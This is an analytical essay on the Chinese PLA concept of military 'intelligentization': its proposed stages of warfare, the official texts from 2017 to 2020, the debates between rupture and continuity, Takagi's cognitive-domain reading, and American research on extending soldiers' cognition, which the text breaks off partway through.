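# The intelligentization of warfare: automated decision-making, extended human cognition and networked machines

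## What intelligentization means

Intelligentization (Chinese: 智能化, *zhinenghua*) is a proposed stage of military development in which a force uses artificial intelligence (AI) throughout its sensing, deciding and acting, including for some of the thinking that commanders and staffs used to do. The idea is most developed in the writings of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. *Zhineng* means "intelligence" or "smart", and the suffix *hua* works like the English "-ization". Translators have also used "smartification" and "AI-ification", and many English texts use "intelligent warfare".

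The PLA treats intelligentization as the third stage in the development of warfare. In the first, mechanization, a force's main advantage came from engines, armour, ships and aircraft. In the second, informatization (also rendered "informationization" or "computerization"), it came from computers, networks and precision weapons. According to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study of 52 Chinese articles for the American research organisation CNA, machines replaced human strength for much of the twentieth century, and armies competed in the range and destructiveness of their platforms. From the 1990s networks connected those platforms, and winning came to depend on gathering information and denying it to the enemy. AI and autonomous machines are supposed to take this process one step further. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*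 (Bassler and Noon, 2021) describes the same stages as a move from a "physical space" through an "information space" to a "cognitive space", where the better decision-maker wins.

PLA writers disagree about where one stage of warfare ends and the next begins. According to 解放军报 (2019), the PLA's daily newspaper, a new form of war has arrived once the technology of the main weapons, the organisation of forces and the way they fight have each changed in kind, one after another. It treats technology as the decisive mark and the other two changes as derived from it. This reasoning has Marxist roots. 解放军报's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an essay on the course of intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against their commanders' will. The 2019 article nevertheless placed current wars on the way to an "advanced stage"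 of informatized war, with intelligent features growing clearer, rather than in a new stage.

Seven years later, the test still gives a mixed result. 张 (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a commentary urging the PLA to compete harder, complains that units with new equipment still plan from old habits and apply the thinking of mechanized war to intelligent platforms. On 7 August 2026 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman described modernization as the combined development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, according to *中国国防部：加快供给先进战斗力 逐步构建智能化军事体系*, a report in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. The ministry therefore does not treat the stages as successive periods. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, a newsletter's reading of the policy, describes a hierarchy that the PLA need not move through in order. An army can therefore be buying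 tanks, data links and drone swarms in the same year, and the "stage" indicates which of them its planners expect to matter most.

### Two terms and a missing definition

Chinese texts use two related terms. "Military intelligentization" (*junshi zhinenghua*) covers every military use of AI, including a program that forecasts which spare parts a brigade will need. "Intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*) is narrower and concerns how the fighting would go, including which machines would take part, at what speed, and under whose orders. Pollpeter and Kerrigan make this distinction themselves and add that Chinese writers often blur it.

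In 2021 neither expression had an agreed official meaning. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most of the articles they studied never defined intelligent warfare, and Bassler and Noon reported that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization. There still seems to be no official definition. *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, from the Japanese business publisher 東洋経済オンライン, finds none in any Chinese law or white paper. It presents as representative a definition by Li Minghai, a senior colonel and professor at the PLA's National Defence University. Li defines intelligentized war as integrated war that rests on an "internet of things" (physical devices connected to a network), uses intelligentized weapons and matching tactics, and takes place on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains.

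Li's wording lists equipment and places without specifying how much of the work AI must do before a war counts as intelligentized, so nobody could use it to decide whether a given war qualifies. A more precise definition may still appear. New Regulations on Military Theory Work took effect in March 2026, and Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, describes them as covering the management of military theory and the content and procedures of its publication.

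### Three strands

In one of the few definitions of intelligentization that Pollpeter and Kerrigan found, published in a Chinese defence newspaper in 2019, AI is used to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence". It helps to distinguish these verbs because they describe different relations between a person and a machine.

Cognitive automation is the use of software for mental work that people used to do, such as recognizing, assessing, planning or choosing. For example, a program can search hours of drone video and mark the vehicles in it, which an analyst once did by eye. Human cognitive extension enlarges what a person can perceive, remember or decide while the person remains part of the process, as a night-vision device or a shared map does. The same program can do either. A program that ranks threats extends an officer's judgement if he weighs the ranking against everything else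 he knows, but replaces it if he always accepts the top entry, even if official procedure leaves the decision to him. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection.

A cyber-physical system joins sensors, computation and physical machinery in a feedback loop, so that software acts on the world and measures the result. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off and measures again. In *Cyber Physical Systems*, Trevino (2020) credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term around 2006. He distinguishes these systems from the internet of things, whose devices mainly connect and compute little, because a cyber-physical system uses its sensor readings to control physical processes by itself. This feedback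 loop is the part of his account that matters for weapons. Trevino, who worked for a security company, also calls the technology a "singularity" that will change the world forever, but offers little evidence for this.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Chinese writers think intelligentized war differs from informatized war because AI is meant to perform functions that people used to perform, whereas information systems assisted people. On this view, cognitive automation is the new element. Informatized forces already used extended human cognition and feedback loops.

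### Command, the decision loop and the human's place in it

Command and control means the authority, people and systems by which a commander directs forces. Much of it is staff work. Officers collect reports, estimate what the enemy intends and draw up several candidate plans, called courses of action, for the commander to compare and choose from. After the orders go out, new reports come in and the staff repeats the process.

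Military writers in China and the United States describe this cycle using the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and fighter pilot. A pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and his action changes what there is to observe. He orients himself by using his training, experience and expectations to make sense of what he sees. A pilot who completes the loop faster than his opponent forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already passed. 中国军网's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article on the PLA's official news site, gives this speed advantage as a main reason for adopting AI. Networks already deliver more data than people can process, so the article proposes embedding intelligent technology in the loop to speed up the whole loop.

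A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The difference can be small in practice, because a recommendation that nobody has time to examine has much the same effect as a decision.

Three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person intervenes once the action has begun. The phrases came from American debates, and PLA writers have adopted them. The 中国军网 article presents them as a path from step-by-step approval to supervision and "eventually" perhaps to a human outside the loop. People would turn from operators into designers of rules and final adjudicators.

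Those two roles are hard to combine. Someone who writes the rules of engagement in advance decides about a class of cases, not a particular aircraft, and he cannot be the final judge of an engagement that ends before he hears of it. The Chinese authors seem aware of the difficulty, since they also want points of human review in the chain and an automatic handover to people whenever the system's confidence is low. That handover would not catch errors the system makes with high confidence.

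### An air-defence battery at three stages

Suppose that an aircraft approaches a site which a battery has to defend. The battery's crew must detect it, identify it, decide whether to shoot and then fire, and the time for all this follows from a short formula:

time available = (detection range − intercept range) ÷ aircraft speed − intercept range ÷ interceptor speed

Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that the aircraft flies at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and that the interceptor averages 750 metres per second and must hit it at least 15 kilometres from the battery. If the battery detects the aircraft at 60 kilometres, the aircraft will reach the intercept point in 150 seconds. The interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, so the crew has 130 seconds to launch it. If the aircraft flies low and stays below the radar's horizon until it is 30 kilometres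 away, the crew has 30 seconds.

A mechanized anti-aircraft battery of the 1940s uses guns, so it engages aircraft at shorter range than a missile battery. Observers with binoculars detect the aircraft, perhaps with help from an early radar. A spotter identifies it by its silhouette and the sound of its engines. The battery commander decides whether to fire, and the gun crew fires. Machinery multiplies the crew's strength, while people do nearly all the thinking. The exception is the predictor, a mechanical computer that calculates where shell and aircraft will meet, which shows that handing a calculation to a machine doesn't require AI.

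In the informatized stage, networked missiles have replaced the guns. Radar detects the aircraft, and data links carry tracks from distant radars to the battery, so its crew can see beyond their own horizon. An electronic interrogator sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A missing reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may also fail to answer. An officer therefore also considers the aircraft's speed, height and route to identify it. The officer decides whether to fire, sometimes after asking a higher headquarters, and an operator launches the missile. Human cognitive extension has changed detection and identification by letting the crew see further and know more. The missile is a cyber-physical system that aims itself after launch. Its seeker measures the target's position, a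 computer corrects the fins, and the seeker measures again.

At the intelligentized stage, software combines data from radar, cameras, microphones and intercepted radio signals into one track, and detects the aircraft from traces too faint for a single sensor. A trained classifier then assigns a probability to each possible identity, for example 94 per cent for an attack drone and 4 per cent for a light civilian aircraft. Another program compares every weapon in the area and proposes which battery should fire, with what, and when. 张 lists this kind of fire allocation first among the tasks in which algorithms are now deeply involved. Cognitive automation now identifies the target and prepares the decision. The machine can also fire, because the software is linked to the launcher, which again forms a cyber-physical system.

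Who decides to fire depends on the setting. With the officer in the loop, he approves each launch. With him on the loop, the battery fires unless he stops it. With him out of the loop, it fires on whatever meets the rules that someone entered earlier. If ten low-flying drones arrive together, an officer who must approve each launch has three seconds for each. He still holds the authority, but he could probably check little in that time.

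The example also shows a weakness in the theory of stages. Phalanx, a ship's gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can search, track and fire automatically by following fixed rules. Machines took over the decision to fire, in narrow cases, long before anyone spoke of intelligentization. AI makes this possible when the target is ambiguous or many weapons have to share many targets, situations in which armed forces used to rely on a person's judgement.

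### Two meanings of "cognitive"

The battery example concerns only a force's own thinking. Chinese texts use the word "cognitive" (*renzhi*) both for this and for attacks on the enemy's thinking.

In their essay *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, 张 and 孟 (2026) write mainly about how cognition changes on their own side in intelligentized war. They argue that the thinking subject, once a commander's individual brain, becomes a fusion of human and machine in which people make qualitative judgments and machines do the quantitative analysis. A commander can put his intuition to the system and get back a plan that contradicts it, or one he had never considered.

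The other meaning appears in the phrase "cognitive domain", which refers to the perceptions and will of leaders, soldiers and publics as targets to attack or defend. 飯田 (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, notes that PLA writers extend the battlefield into the minds of national leaders and commanders. In a December 2025 report quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the Pentagon judged that Beijing sees "cognitive domain operations" as a key part of its pressure on Taiwan, meant to weaken the island's will to resist and deepen its social divisions. A classifier that sorts radar tracks and a rumour meant to frighten voters have almost nothing in common as technology, so we can infer little about one from evidence that the other works.

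The meanings overlap in places. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe Chinese writers who propose misleading an enemy by corrupting the data and algorithms he relies on. A false radar track sent to the battery deceives the classifier and, through it, the officer. 张 and 孟 mention software that extracts an opposing commander's habits from intercepted communications, which automates analysis and helps prepare to manipulate him. Bassler and Noon describe a "cognitive confrontation" in which PLA leaders would dominate opposing commanders psychologically by deciding better and faster.

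That last ambition resembles what American officers call "decision advantage", the ability to decide sooner and better than an opponent. "Algorithmic warfare" is another near equivalent. Bassler and Noon point out that Chinese theorists use the phrase for war in which people and machines collaborate, and that it echoes the language of Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense. The American terms describe a benefit and a method, and people can use them without believing that war has entered a new historical stage.

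## 1991 to 2020: from informatized to intelligentized war

The PLA developed its claim that war passes through stages over about thirty years, drawing much of its material from other countries' wars. The first was the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition used stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellite navigation to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait between 17 January and 28 February 1991. Many Iraqi tanks were of Soviet or Chinese design, so Chinese officers saw an army rather like their own lose in six weeks.

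Masaaki Yatsuzuka describes the Gulf War's effect on Chinese strategy in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (2019), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS). Mao Zedong had planned for a "People's War", in which the PLA would draw a stronger invader deep into Chinese territory and wear it down. Under Jiang Zemin, who led China through the 1990s, the PLA studied how technology had been used in the Gulf and began to prepare for "local wars under high-tech conditions". It expected limited conflicts because the Party did not want a full-scale war to interrupt economic growth. Under Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, the PLA shifted its attention from weapons to the information systems that link weapons, services and headquarters, and the phrase became "local wars under conditions of informatization".

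PLA officers' writing shows the new interest in technology. In *The Chinese Way of War*, Thomas (2020) counted 21 article titles on high-tech war in the journal *China Military Science* between 1999 and 2003, compared with three on active defence and one on People's War. The strategist Li Bingyan complained in 2002 that China's long tradition of stratagems and trickery had kept it from taking technology seriously. He paraphrased Friedrich Engels's view that weapons determine the forms of combat, and urged the PLA to collect "cultural genes" from Western military science.

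Elsa Kania writes in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for the Center for a New American Security, that China's People's Liberation Army failed to keep pace with the information revolution and struggled even with mechanization. That experience left its planners afraid of a second "generational gap" between their forces and those of the United States.

### Matter, energy and information

The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's think-tank, gave the informatized stage a theoretical basis in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. According to *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, the English version of Iida's (飯田) study, the academy named matter, energy and information as the three elements of war. It argued that mechanized armies had won by using matter and energy to destroy people and things, but that information would become critical in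 future wars, when an army could paralyse the enemy's chain of command by non-physical means such as cyberattacks.

A bombing raid shows how information can replace the other two elements. Suppose that a bomb destroys anything within *r* metres of its impact and that half of all bombs fall within *c* metres of the aiming point. The chance that one bomb destroys the target is then roughly

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((r ÷ c)²)

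In an illustrative case, a bomb must land within 10 metres of its target to destroy it. If half the bombs fall within 100 metres of the target, each has a 0.7 per cent chance of destroying it, and the attacker needs about 330 for a 90 per cent chance of success. If half fall within 10 metres, each has a 50 per cent chance and four are enough. The bombs contain the same steel and explosive in both cases. The attacker needs over 300 fewer because he knows more accurately where the target is and can steer the bomb towards it.

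An army that depends this heavily on information also has a new weak point. In *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, says that the PLA plans to exploit it by first attacking information networks, physically or electronically, so that the enemy's sensors, headquarters and weapons can no longer work together. The PLA would then destroy the isolated parts with long-range precision weapons. If the attack on the networks succeeded, large-scale destruction might not be necessary.

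In its 2015 white paper, *China's Military Strategy*, the government made "informatized local wars" the basis of military planning and wrote that "the form of war is accelerating its evolution to informatization". In 2002 it had written, more tentatively, that war was "developing in the direction of informationization". Dahm recalls that the 2002 sentence set off a long argument among Chinese military writers, which produced the doctrine of informatized war. He thinks the PLA has since been repeating this process with intelligentization.

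### How intelligentization entered the theory

PLA officers already used the word "intelligentization" in 2015, but in a narrower sense. Kania (2017) reports in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* that in that year Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the General Staff's informatization department, divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. She explains that the PLA had put information technology into its platforms, was gradually connecting them, and would need AI to process the resulting data. Wang therefore treated intelligentization as the last stage of informatization rather than as a new age of war.

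In January 2016 Pang Hongliang, a PLA strategist, published "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper. Two months later AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match gave the idea of an intelligentized revolution a far larger audience. *China Military Science* ran a summary of a workshop on what the game implied for military command. Kania writes that China's military thinkers, who usually learn from foreign wars, had this time learned from a game. Influential strategists took AlphaGo as proof that a machine could handle analysis as complex as that of war, and one commentator likened the board to a battlefield.

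The comparison between Go and war is weak in several places. A commander sees only part of the enemy's force, whereas both Go players see every stone. He faces an opponent who breaks rules, while the rules of Go never change. He may fight only one large war in his career, but a Go program can practise against itself millions of times. Kania saw a tendency towards "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in the PLA, though she also found Chinese authors who warned that AI was not "all powerful".

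American plans probably mattered as much as the game. In November 2014 the US Defense Department announced its Third Offset strategy, an attempt to keep ahead of rivals through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. The earlier offsets had relied on nuclear weapons and then on stealth and precision. Chinese researchers followed the new strategy closely and worried about a "technological surprise attack". In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video using software. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang of the PLA's Army Training Centre later listed Work's "algorithmic warfare" among the American concepts leading the way to intelligent war. Liu (2023), in *The New Evolution of Warfare*, also names an American study of robot swarms and the US Army's multi-domain operations. The Pentagon thought it was responding to China and Russia.

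The most senior Chinese voice was Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. In March 2017 he told PLA Daily that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization", and he expected AI to change how units were organised and equipped and how they fought. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned. He also used the phrase *wandao chaoche*, which means overtaking another car on a bend, where the leader may lose the advantage it has on a straight road. The PLA had been behind in mechanization and informatization, and AI seemed to offer it a chance to overtake.

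In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan for AI that listed support for command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment among its uses. Kania, who talked to PLA academics around then, found that they knew the concept of intelligentization but had not agreed on a coherent theory of it.

### The official texts, 2017 to 2020

At the Communist Party's 19th National Congress in October 2017, Xi Jinping called for "speeding up development of intelligent military", in NIDS's rather rough translation. According to Yatsuzuka, the debate suddenly grew active after the speech, but he could not tell how its participants would distinguish intelligent from informatized war, or how far they had got in working out what the PLA should do about it.

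The government included the new stage in a July 2019 white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. In the English edition, war is "evolving in form towards informationized warfare" and intelligent warfare is "on the horizon". The Chinese text is 战争形态加速向信息化战争演变，智能化战争初现端倪, which more literally means that the form of war is evolving faster toward informatized war, and intelligentized war is showing its first signs. Dahm argues that the Chinese wording describes an evolution within informatized war and that the official translation hides this. The grammar offers little support for his reading, because the preposition 向 ("toward") makes informatized war the destination. The literal reading is odder, since it implies that the government thought the second stage was still arriving when the third began to appear.

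In August 2020 the PLA's National Defence University, which trains officers from senior colonel upwards, issued a revised *Science of Military Strategy*. Joel Wuthnow's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (China Brief, 2021) compares it with the 2017 revision. The editors wrote in a postscript that they had to adapt to a "major trend in the form of warfare shifting from informationization to intelligentization". A new passage in the chapter on war planning is more cautious, describing "informationized local wars" whose "intelligentized features" are "becoming steadily more apparent". The university had evidently not settled whether intelligentization was a new stage of warfare or a growing feature of the existing one.

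Wuthnow finds that the book is ten pages longer than the 2017 edition, with one new chapter, on logistics, and more mentions of intelligentized equipment in the chapters on the services. He concludes that it is "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, instead sees a "decisive doctrinal turn" that made intelligentized war the dominant paradigm. But Mayer quotes no passage to support this, and Wuthnow's comparison of the two texts is better evidence. Wuthnow also cautions that the book is a textbook, not doctrine, though its editors probably had access to the PLA's secret strategic guidelines.

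The policy changed that autumn. According to Pekingnology, Xi spoke of intelligentization as a guideline for the PLA at a Politburo study session in July, and on 3 November the Party published its proposals for the next five-year plan, which included an instruction to "accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". On 26 November General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, said development was to be "mechanization-based, informatization-led and intelligentization-directed", with machines as the foundation, information systems as the main effort and AI as the future direction. The PLA had worked towards mechanization since the 1950s and added informatization in the 1990s, so intelligentization was the first such addition in about two decades.

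On the same day the defence ministry declared that the PLA had "basically accomplished" mechanization. Sixteen months earlier, in its 2019 white paper, the government had described that task as unfinished. Thomas, writing in June 2020, called the white paper's statement "a total fabrication" and an example of the old stratagem of appearing weak when strong. A simpler explanation is that the government had set 2020 as the target year for basic mechanization, and the ministry announced success a few weeks before the deadline. Even then Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that mechanized and informatized development was "not sufficient", which suggests that the PLA had not been hiding its strength.

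In December 2020, PLA Daily gave a practical reason for the new guideline, saying that intelligent technology would help people control increasingly complex machines and cope with the flood of data from their networks. This argument does not depend on a theory of history, since AI would be useful in any period to staff officers with too many reports to read.

### The mode of production and the mode of war

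PLA theorists nevertheless wanted a historical law, and they took it from Marxist economics. Li Minghai, the National Defence University professor whose definition of intelligentized war has become the usual one, argues that the way people produce in a given age determines the way they fight. Iida summarises his scheme, which comes to this:

| Age | Dominant way of producing | Mode of war |
|---|---|---|
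| Agrarian | Handcraft | "Cold weapon" war with spears and swords |
| Industrial | Machinery | Mechanized war with firearms, tanks, aircraft and ships |
| Information | The information industry | Informatized war, which the side with superior information wins |
| Intelligent | AI that calculates in place of the human brain | Intelligentized war |

Colonel Liu supports the same claim with a sentence he attributes to Engels: "As the mode of production, so the mode of combat." He says people usually work and fight with similar tools, and he cites Germany's Industry 4.0 programme and China's industrial policy as signs that production is becoming intelligent. He argues that armies will follow, because the new industry also designs and builds their weapons.

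Li Shijiang and two colleagues, also at the National Defence University, start from weapons technology, much as PLA Daily did in 2019. They argue from historical cases that AI will bring the next revolution, just as gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete and the steam engine led to tanks, warships and aircraft.

The historical record fits the scheme only loosely. Firearms dominated European battlefields by about 1700, when most people still farmed and craftsmen made the guns by hand, so war changed profoundly before production did. Li Minghai's scheme obscures this mismatch by putting firearms in the industrial age, while Li Shijiang and his colleagues give them an age of their own. Nuclear weapons fit even less well. They probably changed relations between great powers more than any other twentieth-century weapon, yet they have no stage in the sequence, and no new mode of production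 came with them.

When Li Minghai published his argument in 2019, AI did not dominate production in any country. If production determines war, intelligentized war should still have been some way off, and the theory was then a forecast about the economy as much as about armies.

Colonel Liu cites two cases from the fighting in Syria. He reports that late in 2015 Russian forces attacked with ten ground robots, supported by artillery and drones, and he calls this the world's first ground combat by a cluster of robots. In January 2018 Syrian militants sent 13 drones against two Russian bases. The Russians took control of six electronically and destroyed the other seven with air defences. Both cases give his argument little support. The robots worked under an automated command system, but Liu does not say which decisions they made without human control. The defenders of the bases won with jamming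 and anti-aircraft weapons, the standard tools of informatized war. Liu's remaining example is a series of American trials in which algorithms beat human pilots in a simulator.

### Rupture or highest form of informatization

Chinese authors disagree about how much intelligentized war differs from informatized war. Li Shijiang's group and Li Minghai see a break, in which intelligentized war replaces informatized war as mechanized war once replaced older kinds. Iida contrasts their view with that of Wang Li, a researcher at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, who in 2017 described military intelligentization as "the inheritance and development of military informatization". Wang thought AI would get the most out of the mechanized and informatized weapons that China already had, and would change the form of war only gradually.

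Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College wrote in PLA Daily in March 2018 that intelligentized war had begun as a subcategory of informatized war, alongside digital war, which concerned single circuits, and networked war, which concerned whole networks. Intelligentized war concerns the collaboration of human and machine intelligence. They called it "the highest form of informatized warfare" and added that it had "sublated" informatized war. Sublation, a term Marxists took from Hegel, means overcoming a predecessor while preserving it. An author who uses the word can affirm both the rupture and the continuity without specifying what the new stage discards.

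Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering gave the clearest answer in 2019. AI is a kind of information technology, so a war fought with AI is "inevitably informatized warfare", though at a higher level. Whether AI will also transform war as much as engines, networks or nuclear weapons did depends on how the technology develops, and nobody can settle that by defining terms. Iida thinks this position comes closest to what most participants could accept. It also has the advantage that evidence could count for or against it.

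The dispute affects what the PLA should buy. If AI opens a new age, China's backlog in older technologies matters less and the PLA can overtake its rivals. Wu Zhizhong hoped for this when he wrote that the PLA's technological gap was smaller than in earlier, Western-led revolutions, and Bassler and Noon found the same hope of "leapfrog development" among Chinese theorists. If AI is instead the latest stage of informatization, the PLA must first complete the earlier stages. A program that recognizes ships needs thousands of labelled images of ships, sensors that supply new ones and a network that sends its results to someone who can act on them. Kania doubted in 2017 that the PLA could easily collect, manage and share such data about its own forces and its likely opponents. These technical requirements favour the view that AI continues informatization, whatever effect it later has on the conduct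 of war.

### Periods, layers and revolutions

By 2020 the official formula had moved towards treating the stages as layers, each building on the one before. Jacob Stokes (2024), in testimony to a US congressional commission, similarly described informatization as linking the platforms of the mechanized stage to networks such as GPS. AI in turn needs the data that the networks carry.

PLA Daily made a similar point about Syria in its December 2020 article. The war there involved cheap civilian pickup trucks and homemade rockets as well as stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. According to the newspaper, the American and Russian forces were highly informatized and moving towards intelligentization, the Syrian and Turkish armies were mechanized, and the opposition was barely mechanized. The result was "an alternative hybrid warfare" in which all three levels overlapped.

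A defender of the stages can reply that each period is named for what decides its wars, which may be a small part of an army. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, notes in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022) that armoured forces made up less than 10 per cent of German troops in 1939. Most German soldiers still walked, yet historians speak of mechanized war. This reply answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test, because observers may agree only after a war on which part of the force decided it.

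Takagi's example is also evidence against technological determinism, the view that technology alone determines how armies fight. In 1940 the French had many tanks that outperformed the German ones, but they used them to support infantry, as in the previous war. The Germans concentrated theirs in armoured divisions and broke through the Ardennes. Engels's remark that technology changes tactics against the commander's will may hold over decades, once the defeated have copied the victors, but it cannot be used to predict who will win the next war.

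The Chinese theorists are less rigid than their slogan "technology determines tactics" suggests. Li Bingyan in 2002 and General Liu in 2017 both pleaded for a change of thinking, which would have been unnecessary if the right tactics followed from the technology. In January 2020 Chinese authors published a pair of articles on what intelligentized war changes and what it leaves constant. According to Dahm, the constants included the use of violence for a political end and the central role of humans. Determinism seems to serve partly to encourage officers, since it implies that the change will come in any case and that the PLA can only choose whether to lead or to follow. Kania saw a practical advantage in this attitude, because an army that starts from technology may experiment more freely than one that starts from its immediate needs.

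Much of this repeats an earlier debate. Around 1980 Soviet theorists predicted that sensors, computers and long-range precision weapons would merge into a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which could find a target and hit it almost at once. American strategists developed the idea in the 1990s as the "revolution in military affairs". In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski added "network-centric warfare", the thesis that a networked force decides faster and therefore wins. In both debates, authors expected new technology, organisation and concepts to change war together and to give a large advantage to the side that understood this first.

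Kania thinks the important difference between the revolution of the 1990s and intelligentization is who holds the technology. In the earlier revolution, the Soviet Union had the concepts first, but the United States led in the technology. In 2017 Kania judged that the PLA had the technological prerequisites for intelligentization and was also working on the concepts. Another difference is that the revolution of the 1990s left the thinking to commanders. Western historians who discussed revolutions in military affairs usually counted several, including nuclear weapons, and did not tie each one to a new economy.

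In 2003 American forces defeated the Iraqi army in about three weeks, then spent years fighting insurgents whom their sensors could not distinguish from the population. Networks had transformed conventional war but made much less difference to fighting an insurgency. This is a reason for some caution about Colonel Liu's expectation that the side with better algorithms will eventually dispel the "fog of war", since American enthusiasts promised much the same of networks in the 1990s.

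### Takagi's reading: control of the enemy's will

Takagi argues that the core of intelligentized war is direct control of the enemy's will, from presidents and generals down to ordinary citizens, rather than faster decisions and better machines. China wants Taiwan, but an invasion would be difficult and might bring in the United States, so Chinese leaders need a way to win without conventional war. Takagi criticises the Pentagon's 2021 definition of intelligentized warfare for focusing on technology and leaving out the cognitive domain, which Chinese researchers regularly include.

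Takagi's most striking evidence comes from a book by Pang Hongliang, who Takagi says proposed the concept of intelligentized war as early as 2004. Pang imagines a tiny unmanned device, perhaps shaped like a small animal, that enters a leader's room unnoticed. At the chosen moment it threatens the leader or his family with drugs or lethal force and conveys the attacker's demands by text, voice or image. Because such an attack could enrage the public, a disinformation campaign prepares citizens to accept the policy their intimidated leaders then adopt.

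Takagi concedes that this is not an official plan. He also warns that foreigners have mistaken private Chinese writings for policy before, above all *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two air force colonels. He believes that Pang's case is different because Xi Jinping has officially adopted the theory. But the official texts to 2020 show only that the government adopted the word "intelligentized", not everything Pang meant by it. Xi called for an intelligent military, and the government wrote that intelligentized war was showing its first signs and listed AI, quantum information, big data and unmanned weapons among its causes.

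Takagi quotes Li Minghai's definition, which lists the cognitive domain last of seven. Dahm, who read many similar articles, found information networks at the centre. His "cognitive advantage" is the ability to adapt one's own forces faster than the enemy can, which is different from intimidating an enemy leader. Even so, he counts the manipulation of perception among the PLA's long-standing goals, and one of the four operational concepts in the January 2020 articles is called "autonomous cognitive control warfare", although the articles do not explain it. The National Defence University also added a section to its 2020 textbook on wartime political work that includes "breaking enemy resolve". Takagi is therefore right that American accounts had neglected the subject, but the evidence does not show that it is the core of the concept.

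Takagi has his own doubts about feasibility. In the 1920s the Italian general Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing enemy capitals would terrify their people into demanding peace. Takagi points out that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War, and he leaves open whether AI will resemble the tank in 1940 or Douhet's bomber.

For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi reviewed more than 370 articles from PLA Daily. He grouped the expected uses of AI under situational awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and operations in the cognitive domain. Influence on human minds, which he had put at the centre in 2022, is now one of four uses. PLA authors also wrote about malfunctions, biased data and enemies who might manipulate the systems.

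## 2001 to 2026: attempts to extend the soldier's and commander's cognition

Most of the Chinese theory concerns machines that take over mental work. Other researchers, many of them American, have spent the same years trying to help soldiers and commanders do more of that work themselves. Their devices differ greatly in how closely they connect to the nervous system. A display changes what a person sees, and a memory aid changes what he has to remember. An adaptive system also measures the person and alters his task when he seems overloaded. A neural interface exchanges signals with his brain.

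### Displays and memory aids

A thermal sight turns infrared radiation into a picture, so a soldier can see a warm engine in the dark, but he still has to work out whose it is. Wearable devices help only if people can tolerate wearing them. IVAS, a headset that Microsoft developed for the US Army, laid maps and sensor images over the wearer's view. According to the Pentagon's testing office, most soldiers in a 2022 trial of the headset reported symptoms such as headache, eyestrain or nausea.

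A commander's staff keep a list of "critical information requirements", the facts on which the commander's next big decisions depend, such as whether a certain bridge still stands. When many reports arrive at once, the officers who check them against the list fall behind. In *Command and Control at the Autonomy and Cognitive Era*, Desclaux and Prebot propose a tool that would search the reports for these facts. A second part of the tool would stand in for an assistant that helps with the decision, at first using only if-then rules taken from doctrine and plans. They planned to try it in a NATO exercise at the end of 2019 but give no results.

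The tool would leave the commander to choose what matters, unlike the Chinese "command brain", which is meant to propose the plan as well. Because the tool searches for listed facts, it would miss any fact that nobody thought to list, while an officer who reads every report might notice it.

### Machines that measure their user

In the early 2000s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky technology for the Pentagon, ran a programme in "augmented cognition". Its manager, the navy psychologist Dylan Schmorrow, said in an interview, Avionics' *Q&A* (2005), that computers would adapt to their users' mental states.

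Honeywell built one version for infantry platoon leaders. *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System Driven by Real-Time Assessment* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the need with a raid whose commander missed a radio message that the plan had changed. He found out only when another commander grabbed him. He then radioed his own troops, who didn't respond either.

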